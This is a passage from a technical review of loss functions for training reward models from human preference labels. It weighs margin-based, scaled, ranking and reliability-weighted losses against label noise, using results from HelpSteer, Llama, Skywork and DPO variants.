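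More importantly, the researchers did not test whether the scaled loss's extra point on RewardBench led to better responses. They trained a language model with reinforcement learning, using a scaled-loss reward model that they had improved further to a RewardBench score of 94.1, and the language model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 38.1 to 57.6 percent. But they did not repeat this with a reward model trained on the ordinary loss.

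### How much noise the filters left

The researchers removed disputed and nearly tied pairs before training with any of the three losses, so the scaled loss's gain can't have come from giving less weight to the most disputed pairs.

The filter was stricter than it looks, because it left only pairs in which all the annotators whose answers the researchers kept had chosen the same winner. Annotators couldn't choose a tie, so any two who disagreed about the winner were at least two points apart, the gap between slight preferences in opposite directions. Any wider gap exceeded the limit on spread. Two slight preferences against one average a third of a point, which rounds to zero, so the filter removed those pairs too.

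Unanimous labels can still be wrong, mainly on close pairs. If 60 percent of all possible annotators would prefer response A, three random annotators will all choose A 21.6 percent of the time and all choose B 6.4 percent of the time, so about 23 percent of unanimous labels will favour B. If 90 percent would prefer A, only about 0.1 percent of unanimous labels will favour B. When five people judged a pair, the researchers could also have discarded two who disagreed with the other three.

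If people disagree most about pairs with slight preferences, the remaining label noise is concentrated in the pairs that the scaled loss weights least. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the scaled loss may resist annotation errors for this reason. The filter weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Their own tests show that noise mattered about as much as the loss did. All of these runs used the scaled loss and started from the rating-trained model:

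| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Three most similar annotations, disputed pairs removed | 93.7 |
| Three most similar annotations, disputed pairs kept | 92.7 |
| All annotations, disputed pairs kept | 92.3 |

Keeping the disputed pairs lowered the score by 1.0 point, the same amount that using the scaled loss instead of the ordinary loss had raised it from the same starting point. These scores have the same margins of error as the others, so the match is partly a coincidence.

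No run uses the ordinary loss and keeps the disputed pairs, though one would help show why the scaled loss does better. The scaled loss should have a larger lead on the noisier data if it works mainly by resisting noise, but about the same lead or a smaller one if it works by using information about strength, because the strength ratings would be less reliable too.

However, many of the discarded pairs were matters of taste with no right answer. Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators had disagreed, and attributed 44 percent of the disagreements partly to length and 32 percent partly to formatting. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 24 percent. Dropping disputed pairs therefore changes whose preferences the model learns as well as how accurate the labels are.

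Afsharrad and colleagues added errors to the preference strengths in HelpSteer2 by moving every label one degree up or down at random, so that "better" became either "slightly better" or "much better". A slight preference could become a tie, but no preference changed sides. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on these labels with their own loss, averaged 84.6 percent on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 percent when trained on the original labels. When they moved only three quarters of the labels, it averaged 80.8 percent, so scores evidently vary by a few points between runs for reasons unrelated to label quality. The exact degree of each preference made no visible difference beyond that variation.

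## Whether the gain survives more data and cleaner labels

In HelpSteer2, the scaled loss improved on the ordinary loss by about a point with some 7,000 pairs, after the researchers had already removed the disputed ones. A gain like this could shrink with more data, because the ordinary loss can learn preference strength from conflicting verdicts on similar pairs, which leaves less for a margin or a weight to add. It could also shrink with cleaner labels, if strong preferences help mainly because their labels are more often right.

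The effect of more data depends on how often similar pairs recur. A model needs roughly 100 single verdicts on each kind of pair to have a good chance of telling 75 percent agreement from 90 percent. A few thousand pairs on varied topics won't provide that many, but a million might.

### Meta adds a margin, then drops it

Meta has worked at both ends of this range. In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), annotators picked the better of two responses and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta eventually collected 1.4 million of these comparisons. The researchers converted the ratings into margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and also tried margins a third as large. The table shows how often each helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on held-out pairs.

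| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The overall gain is about half a point. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of up to 14 batches, so each overall figure has a margin of error of at least 0.8 points. The comparison between the three models is more precise than that because all three were tested on the same pairs, but the gain is still small. It was largest on the clearest pairs, where the large margins added 1.6 points.

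On the closest pairs, accuracy rose slightly with the small margins and fell slightly with the large ones. Both versions set the margin to zero for these pairs, so the model trained on them with the ordinary loss. The changes must come from what it learned on other pairs, or from chance.

The margins had a clearer effect on the spread of the scores. They pushed scores towards the extremes until they formed two clusters, and the large margins did this more. This fits the formula for the margin loss, which predicts wider gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. Touvron and colleagues warn that this could affect later reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. A margin can make a reward model slightly better at picking the preferred response but make its scores a worse guide to how many people would prefer that response.

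A year later, Meta removed the margin because its benefit had diminished as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This fits the idea that a model with enough comparisons learns preference strength without a margin, but the amount of data wasn't the only thing that had changed.

For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs that annotators had called "better" or "significantly better". This removed the closest pairs, which probably had the least reliable labels, but it also removed most of the variation in preference strength. On Llama 2's larger scale, the remaining pairs would have had margins of 2 or 3, which would have given a model little information about which preferences were stronger. Annotators also edited some preferred responses to improve them, and Meta ranked each edited version above the original. These rankings were probably more accurate than an ordinary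 choice between two similar responses.

As the chat model improved during the Llama 2 project, annotators rated one response "negligibly better" in more pairs and "significantly better" in fewer. Collecting more data from a better model can therefore yield fewer pairs with any margin.

To separate these explanations, Meta would have needed to train reward models with and without the margin on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered pairs. If the margin helped only on the unfiltered pairs, the likely reason would be label noise or the wider range of strengths. If it stopped helping on both as the datasets grew, the likely reason would be the amount of data. Meta's decision to drop the margin was reasonable, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. The margin was also based on how strongly judges said they preferred a response, rather than on the gap between ratings.

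### The ordinary loss on curated data

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2024) also found that the ordinary loss worked best. They selected about 80,000 pairs from 378,000 and trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on them with each of eight losses.

| Loss | RewardBench | How it treats pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | Uses only the winner |
| Ordinary with a temperature | 93.7 | Divides every lead by the same constant |
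| Focal | 93.6 | Gives more weight to pairs the model finds hard |
| Focal with a penalty | 93.4 | Gives less weight to pairs the model already gets clearly right |
| Hinge | 93.3 | Stops once the lead reaches a fixed margin |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | Uses a different curve for every pair alike |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | Pulls every lead to the same fixed value |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | Treats each response separately as good or bad |

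None of the alternatives used rating gaps or judges' stated strength of preference. The two with margins set one value for the whole dataset, so they required the same score gap whether the preferred response was barely better or far better. The focal losses vary the weight by pair, but they base it on how far the model currently scores the preferred response above the other. The result therefore doesn't show whether rating gaps help. The top five scores are also within half a point of one another, which is less than RewardBench's margin of error of about a point.

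Liu and colleagues could have tested score gaps on most of their data. About four fifths of the pairs came from HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, or from Magpie, a set of AI-written conversations. For Magpie, another reward model had scored five responses to each prompt, and each pair matches the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Liu and colleagues selected among these pairs using the average of the two scores rather than the difference.

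Selecting the data changed the results more than most of the losses did. With the ordinary loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 when trained on an existing mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on the 378,000 and 93.8 on the final 80,000. A developer would probably gain more from working on the data than on the loss.

However, the selection did more than remove wrong labels. Mathematics made up half of the selected Magpie pairs. For the safety data, the researchers kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model had judged correctly, which removed difficult pairs as well as mislabelled ones. So the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from lower label noise.

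### Margins that allow for uncertain prompts

Margins might do better if they allowed for noise directly. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give every prompt a scale *q* between 0.5 and 2, with higher values meant for prompts on which preferences are less certain. The main version of their loss subtracts the margin *m* from the model's lead *d* and divides the result by the scale:

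$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{d - m}{q}\right)$$

For a pair with a margin of 3 and a current lead of 1, a *q* of 1 gives the standard margin loss, which pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.88. The push falls to 0.37 when *q* is 2 and rises to 1.96 when *q* is 0.5. The margin stays at 3, so *q* works much like a weight on the pair. In a second version, the researchers divide the lead by *q* before subtracting the margin, so an uncertain prompt with a *q* of 2 needs a lead of 6 to meet the same margin.

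Most prompts in the data have only one pair of responses, which is too little to show how uncertain preferences are for that prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore split the prompts into five groups and trained five helper models, each on four of the groups, then measured each helper's leads on the fifth. A small network then learned which kinds of prompt tend to produce leads that fall short of their margins, and gave those prompts a higher scale. The researchers caution that a shortfall may reflect a difficult task or a helper's mistakes, as well as uncertain preferences.

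They trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2 with about 36,000 usable pairs. A Skywork reward model then compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts. The table gives win rates, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 per degree of strength | 50.6% (47–54) | 54.8% (51–58) |
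| Margin of 0.75 per degree | 51.4% (48–55) | 52.8% (49–56) |
| Soft labels from stated strength | 49.1% (46–52) | 45.8% (42–49) |
| Margin with prompt scale | 55.9% (52–59) | 55.8% (52–59) |
| Margin with prompt scale, adjusted for length | 61.5% (58–65) | 65.3% (62–69) |
| SimPO (ignores strength) | 51.2% (48–55) | 58.9% (56–62) |

Plain margins made no visible difference to the smaller model and helped the larger one a little. Soft labels did worse than ordinary DPO on the larger model, but the researchers' setting made them nearly the same as hard labels. The target was 90 percent even for "slightly better", and almost 99 percent or more for stronger preferences.

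The best method combines margins, prompt scales and an adjustment for response length, so we can't attribute its lead over ordinary DPO to preference strength alone. SimPO, which also adjusts for length but uses the same margin for every pair, beat plain strength-based margins on the larger model.

For that model, Khorasani and colleagues also tested their best method with every prompt scale set to 1. It won 56.6 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO, compared with 65.3 percent when the scales were learned. The version with learned scales also beat the version with fixed scales 57.7 percent of the time. Adapting the loss to the prompt therefore seems to have helped a good deal, whether or not the scale measures uncertainty.

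The intervals account only for variation in the choice of prompts, since each result comes from one training run. Each run processed about 19,000 pairs, roughly half the dataset, so the experiment can't show whether the gain would persist with more data.

### Strong preferences and reliable labels

If people judge strong preferences more reliably, a loss that favours strong preferences also favours accurate labels. Khorasani and colleagues tested that reliability in HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's verdict on a pair. When the remaining annotators agreed on the winner, they checked whether the hidden verdict matched.

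| Average strength given by the other annotators | Hidden verdicts | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher in the strongest group than in the weakest (interval 3.0 to 4.3). This is evidence that stated strength predicts whether another person will pick the same winner.

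But perfect agreement on nearly 4,000 human verdicts is suspicious, because the filter from HelpSteer2 would produce it. The filter limited how far apart annotators' verdicts could be, so a pair on which they disagreed about the winner was kept only if all of them had said "slightly better". Every remaining disagreement would then fall in the weakest group, and the other two groups would show 100 percent agreement however much the original annotators had disagreed.

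Much the same team made HelpSteer3. Khorasani and colleagues found that on every pair that wasn't a tie, all the annotators behind the label agreed with it, which this filter would also produce. If HelpSteer3 went through the same process, the 3.65 points come partly from the filter, and all the methods in the training comparison learned from labels with the visible disagreements already removed.

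The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not filter for agreement. People chose the same side again 73.9 percent of the time when their first verdict was "much better" and 58.6 percent of the time when it was "slightly better". There were so few pairs that the difference could be chance. The researchers considered 58.6 percent too low and tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" verdict.

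Both results concern stated strength of preference, so neither shows that labels are more reliable when the rating gap is wide. They should be, because a random error is less likely to reverse a wide gap than a narrow one. In the earlier worked example with one rater per response, the higher-rated response is truly better in 66 percent of pairs with a one-point gap, 79 percent with a two-point gap and 89 percent with a three-point gap.

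### Comparing strengths only within a group

Differences between annotators are another source of noise, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". In ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues deal with this by sorting comparisons into groups in which strengths should be comparable, such as all the comparisons made by one annotator. They use only the order of the strengths within each group. For a group of two, with a lead of *d*<sub>1</sub> on the stronger preference and *d*<sub>2</sub> on the weaker, the loss is

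$$-\log \frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2} + 1} \; - \; \log \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2} + 1}$$

The second term is the ordinary loss for the weaker preference. The first can be rewritten as

$$-\log \sigma\left(d_1 - \log(1 + e^{d_2})\right)$$

This is a margin loss whose margin depends on the model's current lead on the weaker preference. If that lead is 1, the margin is 1.31. As in Chittepu and colleagues' method, the developer doesn't have to convert preference strength into units of reward. The first term also pushes down the lead on the weaker preference, which may restrain the model even when the order is wrong.

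Kaufmann and colleagues tested that possibility by assigning the strengths at random. On held-out pairs from MultiPref, the dataset used for training, models trained with random strengths still beat models trained with the ordinary loss for its usual three passes through the data, so at least some of the improvement did not come from preference strength. The ranking loss probably helped by reducing overfitting, since the ordinary loss did better on those pairs after two passes than after three.

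On RewardBench 2, random strengths gave no such benefit, while strengths measured by agreement among four annotators gave the 3.0-point gain reported earlier, so the measured strengths contained useful information. The model trained with them also matched the ordinary loss's final score using about 30 percent fewer pairs. This is compatible with Meta's experience, since information that reduces the number of pairs needed should matter less when pairs are plentiful.

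However, agreement among annotators reflects how reliable a label is as well as how strong the preference is. A winner chosen by all four annotators is less likely to be a mistake than one chosen by three. Randomizing the strengths removes both kinds of information, so this control can't show which one produced the 3.0 points.

Kaufmann and colleagues came closest to using rating gaps in four simulated control tasks, including walking and driving. They measured preference strength by the difference between the true scores of two attempts, which is equivalent to a rating gap without error. The reward models generally became more accurate, and the behaviour trained from them generally improved, but many of the differences were within the margin of error over five runs.

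Ranking within groups could also work for ordinary rating gaps. Some of the painting experts gave extreme scores far more often than others, so a two-point gap didn't mean the same thing from every expert. Ranking each expert's gaps separately would remove that difference, but it wouldn't correct random errors in the ratings.

### Controls for label noise

Several controls could help show whether a gap-based loss benefits from preference strength or from more reliable labels. The table shows the advantage over the ordinary loss expected under each explanation.

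| Control | If gaps help by measuring strength | If gaps help by marking reliable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or filter the labels, then train both losses on the same pairs | The advantage remains | The advantage shrinks |
| Shuffle the gaps among pairs | The advantage disappears | The advantage disappears |
| Use weights based only on label reliability | These weights do worse than gaps | These weights do as well as gaps |
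| Flip a known share of labels, mostly on close pairs | The advantage changes little | The advantage grows |

Training both losses on the same filtered pairs makes the comparison fair, but developers also need results on the unfiltered pairs to see how much filtering changed the gain. The HelpSteer2 researchers compared the ordinary and scaled losses only on filtered pairs, and they used the preference strength that judges stated, not rating gaps. In tests of rating gaps, Amini, Viano, Chittepu and their colleagues removed no noisy pairs. Kim and colleagues removed known faulty ratings from UltraFeedback for both methods, but didn't measure whether this changed the gain.

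Shuffling the gaps shows whether they contain any useful information or whether the gain comes only from a better-shaped loss. Two experiments came close to this test. Kim and colleagues got a worse model when they gave every pair the same soft label, and Chittepu and colleagues got worse text when they reversed some of their strength comparisons at random. The gaps evidently helped in both cases, but they may have helped by marking which labels were reliable.

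A stricter version would shuffle gaps only among pairs with equally reliable labels, such as pairs where the same number of independent judges agreed. This would remove the information about strength while keeping reliability the same. No published experiment seems to have done this with rating gaps.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) provide the most relevant evidence for the other two controls in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They flipped up to 30 percent of the labels in about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label counts in full, at 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at 0 the label is reversed. The weight depends only on how strongly the model contradicts the label after some initial training, not on rating gaps.

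A Skywork reward model compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Same soft label for every pair | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Correction for the known flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
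| Reliability weights | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |

Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the number of wrong labels grew, while performance with reliability weights stayed level. The weighted version also won 52.8 percent of the time with no added label flips, perhaps because the original AI labels contained errors. A gap-based loss that beats ordinary DPO by a few points may therefore do no more than reliability weights would. Luo and colleagues did not test a gap-based loss, so their experiment can't show which would win.

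Even the reliability weights may not have worked mainly by finding wrong labels. In tests with added label flips, they marked 30 to 31 percent of the flipped labels as suspect, but also 11 to 13 percent of the correct ones. PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each label with its reverse, did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods may have helped partly by restraining the model, as the random strengths did for Kaufmann and colleagues.

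There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one verdict. Suppose that a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and that the developer somehow knows the true lead. Luo and colleagues show that the best possible guess about whether the label is flipped is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d|}}$$

Rating errors reverse 27 percent of pairs with a true lead of 1 and 5 percent of pairs with a lead of 3. The reversed pairs are therefore mostly close ones, where flips are hardest to detect, whereas Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random regardless of the gap. Asking several new judges to compare the close pairs directly would identify wrong labels better than a weight calculated from the single existing label.

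In the closest test with rating gaps, Viano and colleagues swapped some of the ratings but kept the recorded winners. They conclude that their methods can withstand the resulting errors in the gaps if the developer tunes them properly, but this test did not include wrong labels.

Two comparisons still seem to be missing for rating gaps. One would compare a gap-based loss with reliability weights on the same pairs, where the flipped labels are known and concentrated among pairs with close ratings. The other would have new judges compare the pairs directly to correct the labels, then train models with the ordinary and gap-based losses on both the original and the corrected labels. Either could use UltraFeedback, which already has the ratings, though the second would also need the new judgments, which would be most of the extra work.
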